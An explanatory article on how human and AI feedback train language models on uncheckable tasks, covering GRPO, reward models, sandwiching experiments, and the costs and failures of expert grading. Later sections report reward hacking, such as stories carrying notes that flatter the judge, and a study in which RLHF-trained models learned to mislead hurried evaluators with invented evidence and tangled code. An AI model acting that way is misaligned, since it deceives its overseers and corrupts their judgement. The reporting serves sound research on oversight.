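# Human and AI Feedback for Training Models Beyond Their Current Capability

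## How feedback trains a language model when answers cannot be checked

Feedback is any judgement of a language model's outputs that the training procedure uses to change the model. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. The model picks up most of its knowledge this way, but a model trained only to predict text may well continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore use feedback in a second phase, called post-training, to make some kinds of output more likely and others less likely. For some tasks, a program can supply this feedback. For many others, including much of the work people most want from AI, a person or an AI model has to read the output and judge it.

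### Tasks with a checker and tasks without one

When a model writes a function that sorts a list of numbers, a unit test can check it. The test is a short program that runs the function on a known input, such as 3, 1, 2, and checks that the result is 1, 2, 3. Sorting is therefore a *verifiable task*, meaning that a machine can check the output with very little computation, as often as training needs. To train the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek graded competition code by running it against test cases and mathematics by comparing the final answer with a known one.

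When a model is asked to plan the first experiment in a research project, two competent plans may not share a sentence. A plan may ask the right question but choose a control group that makes the result worthless, and only a reader who knows the subject will notice. Running the experiment would be the closest equivalent to a unit test, but that could take months, and an experiment that fails may still have been worth running. The only test of a short story is its readers' judgment. A philosophical argument can be partly checked, because a logician can tell whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But much of the argument's worth depends on whether the premises are plausible, and philosophers disagree about that.

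Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call tasks whose answers cannot be checked "fuzzy". Their experiments use two such tasks, writing 1,000-word short stories and writing 1,000-word experiment plans for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. As *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) explains, these tasks are difficult partly because an open-ended output can satisfy some parts of a request and fail others, so a plain pass or fail leaves out most of what a grader could say about it.

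The hard cases are tasks that no program can score, but a program can score some tasks that have no answer key. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) reports training on 12 programming-contest problems without reference solutions. A computer ran each submitted program and scored the result. Two small models trained this way also improved on ordinary coding benchmarks with exact answers, by 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points on average.

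### One step of training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each, and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. One widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

The trainer gives the policy a prompt, such as a request for a story about a lighthouse, and samples several outputs. Sampling involves chance, so the stories differ. Suppose a grader scores four stories 2, 4, 4 and 6. The trainer subtracts the mean, 4, from each score to get that story's *advantage*, which is how far it scored above or below the average for that prompt.

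| Story | Score | Advantage | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | pushed down |
| B | 4 | 0 | no push |
| C | 4 | 0 | no push |
| D | 6 | +2 | pushed up |

An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters so that the token choices in story D become slightly more probable and those in story A slightly less. Every token in a story gets the same advantage, so a good opening paragraph in a bad story loses probability along with the rest. Training relies on large numbers of samples to average out such errors. The updated policy then writes new outputs, and the cycle repeats. To train its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 outputs per question. Its method also limits how much changing an output's probability can improve the training objective in one update, and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference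 copy of the model.

Subtracting the mean removes any error that the grader makes equally on every story. If it scores each story one point too high, the scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7 yield the same advantages as before. Errors that differ between stories remain and can distort training. Suppose story A is the longest, and the grader, which overrates length, gives it 8 instead of 2. The mean rises to 5.5 and the advantages become +2.5, −1.5, −1.5 and +0.5. Training now reinforces the worst story most strongly and discourages two decent ones that the grader scored correctly.

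If all four stories get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often this happens when a checker marks answers simply right or wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all the answers in a group of G get the same mark with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, this happens about two times in three for a problem the policy solves one time in twenty. Across some 215,000 mathematics problems, they put the share of such groups at 44%. A judge with a finer scale should produce fewer ties, though *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) warns that ties cluster at the maximum score, which many satisfactory answers earn despite real differences between them.

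GRPO in its original form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6, the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. This division changes how much weight each prompt gets. Bay and Yearick show that with right-or-wrong marks, it shifts weight towards problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With a judge's scores, it can magnify small differences. In a group scored 4, 4, 4 and 5, the top story gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the 1.41 that story D received for scoring two points above average. If the extra point was a grading accident, the policy still learns from it. Some versions of the method leave the division out.

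### Where the score comes from

People cannot do this grading as fast as training requires. A training step the size of DeepSeek's contains 512 outputs, and a single reviewer spending ten minutes on each research plan would need 85 hours to grade them all.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way round the problem for simulated robots and Atari games. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. A neural network then learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward for everything the contractors never saw. Such a network is a *reward model*: a model trained on earlier judgements to predict a score for new outputs. The link between scores and choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Written for two outputs A and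 B with scores r(A) and r(B), it is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If A leads by one point, it should win 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The method suits behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate. It taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time, and in general people had to look at less than 1% of what the system did.

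OpenAI applied the idea to a general-purpose assistant, InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three stages. Hired contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This is *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability of a demonstrated output, token by token, and uses no scores. The contractors then ranked outputs from the models, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the policy against that reward model. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People who compared the results preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

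Later in 2022, Anthropic replaced human judgments of harmfulness with a language model's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had the model choose the less harmful of two answers using about ten written principles, then trained a reward model on its choices. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People still judged which answers were helpful. AI labels cost far less than human ones and have since spread widely, but according to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown.

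A developer can also skip the reward model and use a language model, called a *judge*, to grade the policy's outputs during training. The judge may return one overall score, or it may go through a list of weighted criteria (a rubric) and add up the weights of those the output meets. The judge's output often includes an explanation of the grade, but standard reinforcement learning uses only the score.

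DeepSeek combined the two techniques. Its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order in case the model favoured whichever came first. The company kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a reward model on them. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that longer training against them could teach the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

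The number used in training is a *proxy reward*, whatever produces it. It stands in for the judgement the developer wants, and in the lighthouse example the two differed over story length. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after increases in the proxy reward stop bringing real improvement.

In *distillation*, one model learns to imitate another's outputs or token probabilities, without a grader. DeepSeek used R1 this way to produce several smaller reasoning models. The training information still has a source, as it does with a reward model, which only passes on the judgements it learned from. That source can be a human expert, a model stronger than the policy, the policy itself or a model of equal ability, or a judge weaker than the policy.

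### Experiments when nobody can grade the real case

Suppose a model already writes better research plans than any available reviewer can assess. If a new training method raises its scores, nobody can tell whether the plans improved. Researchers therefore study a scaled-down case in which someone can judge whether the outputs improved, and they exclude that person from the training.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a design of this kind in 2021 and called it *sandwiching*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it in detail in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, by training it or by any other means, without help from the experts or from existing expert writing. In Cotra's example, people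 with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The experts only evaluate the result at the end. They must not help earlier, because the experiment imitates a situation in which there are no experts to ask.

Bowman and colleagues' first experiment was more modest than their design and did not train a model. Participants chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering difficult exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes for. Existing answer keys took the place of experts. With the assistant, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The samples were small, with 100 questions and four participants per task. The team had excluded a fifth participant from each task for scoring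 higher unaided than the model's best result, because the design requires participants who are less capable than the model.

Later experiments often replace the people with models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and fine-tuned a much larger model on its labels, holding back the true answers for measurement. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write stories, and used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 in place of the human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 served as a *gold judge*, a trusted evaluator that experimenters use to measure whether the policy truly improved. Ye and Benton relax Cotra's rule, because their expert also gives feedback during training. They ration that feedback to imitate a setting where experts exist but have little time.

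The usual measure of success in these experiments is *performance gap recovered*, which Burns and colleagues defined:

performance gap recovered = (method − start) / (ceiling − start).

If a model scores 50 before training and 82 after, and the best achievable score is 90, the training method has recovered (82 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 32/40 = 0.8 of the gap. This value is 0 if the model doesn't improve, 1 if it reaches the best achievable score, and negative if it gets worse.

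The fraction does not always mean the same thing in different papers. Burns and colleagues set the start at the weak supervisor's performance and the ceiling at the performance of the strong model after training on true answers. Ye and Benton start from the policy's own baseline, and their ceiling is the score it reaches when every reward comes directly from the expert model. A value of 1 in their story experiment therefore means that Opus scores the policy's stories as highly as those of a policy trained on Opus's scores, though human readers might rank the stories differently.

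The size of the gap also affects what the recovered fraction means. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the gap was 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering half of it would be a gain of 19.5 points for stories and 9 for research plans. When the gap is small, the fraction is also more sensitive to measurement error. If the starting score is 50 and the ceiling is 54, a one-point error in the method's score changes the fraction by 0.25. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story vary with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, so only averages over many stories are usable.

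Burns and colleagues raise the more basic concern that the approach may work less well on a model that surpasses every human. Their strong models had already read a great deal of competent human work, so a weak supervisor may have needed only to elicit, or bring out, an ability that was already easy to access. A superhuman model will have seen no examples of work at its own level, and its best abilities could be harder to elicit than these experiments suggest.

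## When feedback can take a model beyond what it can already do

Burns and colleagues worried that their weak supervisors had only brought out abilities the strong model already had. Taking a model "beyond" its present level can mean this, as when a model that solves a problem once in twenty attempts learns to solve it nearly every time. It can also mean that the model learns to solve a problem it would have failed however often it tried. A benchmark that allows one attempt per problem cannot distinguish the two, because the score rises in both cases.

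*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's *capability boundary* as the set of problems it solves at least once given unlimited attempts. Training that adds a problem to this set is *capability expansion*, and training that raises the success rate on a problem already in the set is *efficiency improvement*. Under this definition, expansion is almost impossible to demonstrate, because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability and would eventually produce any answer. Experimenters therefore allow a fixed number of attempts, often 128 or 256, and treat a problem as out of reach if all of them fail. This cutoff is imprecise, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

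Efficiency improvement can be very useful. If a model writes one excellent research plan in 200 and its user cannot tell which one it is, the user in effect has a model that writes mediocre plans.

To improve in either sense, the policy needs a signal that plain sampling does not supply. It can come from four places:

- Selection among samples. The policy writes every output itself, and the judge adds only the choice between them.
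- A better-informed teacher, which can write a solution that the policy would not have found.
- Tools and the outside world. Running a program or an experiment can produce facts that neither the policy nor the judge had.
- More computation per judgement. A judge that reasons before scoring can catch errors it would miss at a glance, and averaging repeated grades helps too, as Ye and Benton found. Strictly speaking this adds no information, but it makes usable what the judge already holds.

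### What selection can add

Suppose a policy gets 30% of questions right, and a judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 24 of the 30 right ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 63% of the accepted answers are right. If the policy learns to imitate the accepted answers perfectly, its accuracy rises from 30% to 63%, even though it wrote every answer it learned from. If the judge instead accepted 80% of right and wrong answers alike, it would accept 24 right answers and 56 wrong ones, and the share of right answers would stay at 30%.

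A judge multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of its two acceptance rates. For the first judge, that ratio is 80/20 = 4, which raises the odds from 30:70 to 120:70. The same judge would lift a policy that is right 1% of the time to only about 4%.

A second round with this judge might multiply the odds by four again, raising accuracy from 63% to 87%, but only if the judge's mistakes are random. If it always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, the 14 wrong answers that passed the first time will all pass again, and the second round won't improve accuracy. The first round has also increased those answers from 14% of the policy's output to 37%.

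With a perfect checker, more attempts always help. A policy that succeeds with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in N tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Drawing N samples from a model and keeping the best is called *best-of-N*. If each sample has a p = 10% chance of being right and N = 16, a perfect checker finds a right answer with probability 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. If the checker is instead a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and we pick at random among the answers it accepts, the final answer is right only 31% of the time. Raising N from 16 to 1,000 would not help, because the judge would accept more wrong answers along with the right ones. If p is zero, even the perfect checker has no right answer to select.

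### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give this reasoning a general form. Write J(f) for the average true quality of the outputs of a generator f. A verifier g scores each output, and a rule turns the score into a weight w, for example 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The reweighted generator produces output y to prompt x with probability proportional to f(y | x) × w(x, y). The *generation-verification gap* is the gain from the reweighting:

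gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f).

In the example above, the gap is 33 percentage points with the first judge and zero with the second. When a model judges its own outputs, f and g are the same model. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement, because a generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

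Three conditions must hold for a model to improve by training on its own outputs, weighted by feedback. The outputs must vary in quality, the weights must favour the better ones, and the updated model must closely reproduce the reweighted distribution. The improvement is then at least the difference in average quality between the reweighted and original outputs, minus any quality lost when the model is updated.

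Verification is often easier than generation, but not on every task. Checking a trivia answer takes the same fact as giving it. On a set of trivia questions, the largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly, and selecting among its answers by its own judgment added less than one point. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a finished grid should be far easier than filling one in, the same method raised the model's score from 9% to 26%. Smaller Qwen2 models gained essentially nothing on sudoku, and Song and colleagues suspect that they lacked the reasoning needed even to check a grid. Judging a research plan probably involves both cases. A judge might spot a missing control group that it would have forgotten itself, but it cannot notice that someone has already run the same experiment unless it knows about that work.

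When separate models generated and verified answers, a more capable verifier widened the gap, while a more capable generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect. As the arithmetic would suggest, the gap shrank over repeated rounds of self-judging. On grade-school mathematics problems, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size.

### Sharpening

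The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that training a model on its own judgements cannot create information that the model lacks. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that such training can still help by giving the model access to knowledge it already holds but cannot easily express. They call this process *sharpening*, which means moving probability towards the outputs that the model rates most highly. Their theory uses the simplest possible rating, the probability that the model assigns to the whole output.

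A model can fail to produce the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose it begins its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. *Greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at every step, starts with A and misses the most probable answer. In the worst case, finding the most probable answer is computationally intractable, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. The model can therefore sample many answers, keep the most probable one and train on it. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding will find the most probable answer once its probability exceeds one half.

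Sharpening helps only if the answers a model is most confident in tend to be its better ones. Otherwise it reinforces confident mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks. They drew 50 samples and kept the most probable one, which often beat greedy decoding.

The favourite answer must also appear in the samples. Their measure of this, the *coverage coefficient*, is the average over prompts of 1/π(y* | x), where π(y* | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with its favourite, y*. If the favourite appears once in 50 samples on every prompt, the coefficient is 50. They prove that for any method that only samples from the model and reads off probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient, which can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Reinforcement learning that deliberately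 explores unusual answers can avoid this limit when the problem has enough structure. The guarantees for reinforcement learning also require the favourite to be more probable than the runner-up by some fixed factor, called a margin, because two answers with almost equal rewards are hard to tell apart.

Sharpening explains some training gains well. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against AI judges, and their sampled answers became more accurate mostly because they concentrated on the answer that greedy decoding already gave. But sharpening does not explain everything that reinforcement learning does when the reward comes from real answer keys. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sharpened a 4-billion-parameter model without training, by sampling from its output probabilities raised to the fourth power. This gained about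 2 points on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 13 from reinforcement learning, and brought no consistent gain on problems from AIME, a much harder American competition.

They then let the untrained model write the answers and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, nearly matching the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the untrained model to open with the word "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, produced about a third of the gain. Training had therefore changed fairly few decisions, most of which could not have been identified from the untrained model's own confidence.

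### When a flawed score still pushes the right way

Most judges return a graded score, and reinforcement learning uses all of it. Ye and Benton derive a condition for when training on such a score improves the outputs by the standard one really cares about. Let R(x, y) be the true reward for output y to prompt x. The policy's true performance is the average over prompts of

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y),

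where the sum runs over all possible outputs. If one step of training changes each probability by Δπ(y | x), J changes by the average of Σ Δπ(y | x) R(x, y). Reinforcement learning raises or lowers an output's probability roughly in proportion to its current probability and to its advantage A under the proxy reward:

Δπ(y | x) ≈ η π(y | x) A(x, y),

where η is the size of the step. Putting this into the previous expression gives

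ΔJ ≈ η × average of R(x, y) A(x, y),

with the average taken over the outputs that the policy currently writes. The expected true improvement is therefore proportional to the average product of true reward and proxy advantage. Because the advantages for each prompt average zero, this is positive exactly when the two are positively correlated within prompts, on balance. The proxy can be wrong about many outputs and still improve the policy.

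The four lighthouse stories from the previous section have true scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6. An accurate grader gives them advantages of −2, 0, 0 and +2. Multiplying each true score by its advantage gives −4, 0, 0 and 12, which average 2. The grader that overrated the long story gave advantages of +2.5, −1.5, −1.5 and +0.5, so the products are 5, −6, −6 and 3, which average −1. One small training step on these four stories using that grader's advantages would make the policy worse, by half as much as the accurate grader's would improve it.

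The condition holds only near the current policy. It is only first-order in η, and it assumes that each output's probability moves independently, whereas in a real network changing one output's probability also changes others. More seriously, the average covers only what the policy writes now. Suppose one story in 1,000 ends with a note telling the judge that the story is a masterpiece, and the judge gives it full marks. Such stories hardly affect the average at first, but they have a large advantage, so every update makes the notes more common, until the judge's response to them determines most of the reward. Ye and Benton found that the correlation between proxy and true reward fell during training, and that in some later rounds the true score dropped while the measured correlation was still positive.

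### Does reinforcement learning add ability or concentrate it?

The factor π(y | x) in the update also means that an output the policy never writes contributes nothing to the update, however good it would be. Researchers have argued since 2025 about how much this limits training. Their experiments use tasks with checkable answers, because counting rare successes requires a reliable checker.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With a single attempt, the trained models solved more problems, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion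 parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but loses some of the rarer ones.

A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand for the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and lucky guesses rarely pass unit tests. By contrast, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions stayed above its base model at every number of attempts (k), which fits the idea that a teacher adds something new.

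The likely mechanism is the tied group described in the previous section, where the policy learns nothing from the hardest problems because every attempt at them fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to break the tie with a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at the edge of what the policy could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher left it half a point below.

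Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object to the test. If a policy solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, so its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts (pass@256) is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions. A falling pass@256 score may therefore hide real gains. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems with no successes so far, by making the failed attempts less likely, raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

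Their refined method is weaker evidence of new ability. Its pass@256 was 10 points higher than the base model's on AIME 2025, but that exam has 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. On three larger benchmarks, the difference was between 0 and 0.4 points. The method still did better than a standard one, which scored 3 to 10 points below the base model on each of the four benchmarks.

Others have replied that the training was too short. The best-known example is ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, but the gains levelled off on others. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) restarted a run that had apparently stopped improving, and another 2,000 steps raised accuracy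 from 30% to 41%. The paper also supports Yue and colleagues. A different model solved 29 problems by greedy decoding only after reinforcement learning, but its base version could solve each of them within 64 attempts.

The clearest case of a new ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned an old puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward produced no progress. They then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. This gave the model a signal to learn from, but it stalled after about 100 steps with almost no program passing every test. They then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For some 450 steps fewer than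 1% of the programs passed, and then the success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. In a separate set of programming tasks, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but mostly failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

Reinforcement learning may add most by helping models combine skills in new ways. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds chains of reasoning that the base model did not have by making single steps more reliable. This is plausible because a chain of ten steps succeeds 3% of the time if each step works 70% of the time, but 60% of the time if each works 95% of the time. On the strict definition, that would still be an efficiency improvement, although a user would probably see it as a new ability. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model that had seen examples of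 two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts, while a model that knew the individual steps but had seen no combined problems did not improve at all. This conflicts with an earlier result in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it had only practised separately.

As of late 2026, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues on ordinary training runs with pass-or-fail rewards. The engineering report *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a typical case in which, with 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a longer run as a result. But Yue and colleagues' conclusion does not hold for reinforcement learning in general. New abilities have appeared most clearly where the policy had help with problems it always failed, such as partial credit or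 a few worked solutions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that training sharpens what a model already does well and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The models in the main experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest models.

Pass@k is undefined for stories and research plans because they have no pass mark. But a judge's graded score gives partial credit on every output, so training need not stall as it did for Sun and colleagues when every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues also used partial credit, but it stopped working after about 100 steps and they needed an exact test to finish training, which fuzzy tasks don't have.

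## Feedback from human experts

When a task has no exact test, developers usually get their most trusted judgements from people who do the work professionally. An experienced researcher can pick the best of several research plans, as a judge model does, but can also write a plan that the policy would never have produced. Expert time is expensive, though, and the policy can learn to exploit an expert's mistakes just as it can a judge model's.

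### What an expert can supply

Suppose the policy has written a plan for an experiment, and its choice of control group makes the result worthless. An expert could respond in any of these ways:

| Feedback | What the expert does | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes a good plan from scratch | Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's plan |
| Correction | Replaces the control group and keeps the rest | Fine-tuning on the edited plan, or a preference for it over the original |
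| Ranking | Picks the better of this plan and another | Training data for a reward model |
| Rating | Gives the plan 3 out of 10 | A reward for this plan, or training data for a judge |
| Criteria | Lists what a good plan must contain | A rubric that a judge applies to later plans |
| Written critique | Explains why the control group fails | Text that guides a revision, a judge or the policy |
| Direction | Decides that another experiment matters more | Instructions to the model, which can also shape its later training tasks |

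A demonstration takes about as long as the work itself. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, describes a project at Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The list of criteria is the most reusable part, because a judge can apply it to thousands of outputs that the expert never sees. Physicians have written such lists for medical answers.

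Rankings and ratings are quicker, but the expert still has to read the output. According to Lambert, developers mostly train on rankings. One advantage of rankings is that two experts can agree on which plan is better even if they use a ten-point scale differently, with one never going above 7. A ranking records little, though. In Anthropic's early work, people marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, but Anthropic trained the reward model only on which answer they preferred. The preferred answer can also be bad. If both plans have a worthless control group, the ranking shows only which plan is less bad overall.

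Rankings also go out of date. They work best when experts compare outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, since other models make different mistakes. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the supplier delivers rankings in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer discards more of the early batches than the later ones, because the two sides are still settling the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Developers have to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead, so a team whose model is late may pay for comparisons of outputs it no longer cares about. Demonstrations don't have this problem, because they don't depend on what the current model writes.

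### What expert time costs

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI models, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120. Most of the work pays much less. The median of 3,262 advertised rates was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a live index of vacancies. A typical listing at that level, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers people with some graduate study or a few years' experience $50 to $60 an hour to write research questions, answers and evaluation materials.

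Pay is a poor guide to expertise. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists rates for law, medicine and finance that range from $24 an hour on the worst-paying platform to $300 on the best. Hourly rates are also a poor guide to income, since projects can end without warning. In the 凤凰网 article, one worker's project was paused two days after she started and cancelled a few days later.

In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, an announcement of new investment, Mercor's chief executive puts the company's network at more than five million experts (Foody, 2026). Mercor told 凤凰网 that about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, which is 0.6% of the network. According to rawveg's essay *Four Million Dollars a Day*, The New York Times reported in July 2026 that Mercor pays more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $4 million a day. The essay also cites a lower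 figure from Foody of over $1.5 million. These totals work out at between $50 and $133 per contractor per day, so the average contractor probably works only a few hours a day.

Experts are too expensive to supply the reward directly. Grading research plans for one training step at DeepSeek's scale would take 85 hours and cost about $10,000 at a software engineer's rate of $120 an hour. A run of 10,400 steps would cost more than $100 million. Developers therefore use expert time to build a reusable reward model, rubric, or judge trained on the experts' ratings.

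### When human judgement fails

An evaluator who is short of time will miss some errors, and training can make those errors harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, after seeing the model's argument for one of them. They earned $3 for a correct choice and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could test it on their own inputs.

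After RLHF, the models were correct hardly more often than before, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Wen and colleagues then looked at the questions the model got wrong both before and after training. When the reward model was built from careful human judgements of answers to this kind of question, readers accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. When it was built from the votes of ordinary chatbot users, acceptance rose from 47% to 70%. For incorrect programs, acceptance rose from 30% to 48%.

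The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied on running a few simple tests, which the code often passed. During training, Wen and colleagues had rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, to imitate their evaluators, who wrote two or three simple tests per program. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

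The evaluators were competent but worked quickly, and a specialist with a few hours to spare would have caught more errors. However, developers buy judgements in large numbers, so hurried grading is closer to normal practice. To help human graders, researchers have tried giving them an AI critic that points out possible errors.

In the programming experiment, two evaluators' verdicts on the same programs had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The usual remedy for disagreement is to average several people's verdicts, but this removes only the errors that each person makes independently. These evaluators seem to have shared many errors, because their verdicts correlated less with whether the program was correct (0.49) than with one another. If each verdict is a shared opinion plus independent personal error, averaging any number of similar evaluators would raise the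 correlation with correctness to at most 0.49/√0.63, or about 0.62.

There may be no correct verdict on a short story for the average judgement to approach. If six editors in ten prefer a spare story to an ornate one, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the spare story a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards spare stories for every reader, including those who agree with the other four editors. A developer who wants to preserve such differences has to record who made each judgement, or choose whose taste the model should follow.

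Working conditions probably add further errors. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the American trade union CWA, data workers complain of time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training. The worker whose first project disappeared joined her next one at 6:30 on a Sunday evening and graded conversations until she had to sleep. Tired people presumably rely more on whatever is quickest to notice, which could include an answer's opening words, length and formatting, all on Lambert's list of known biases in preference data.

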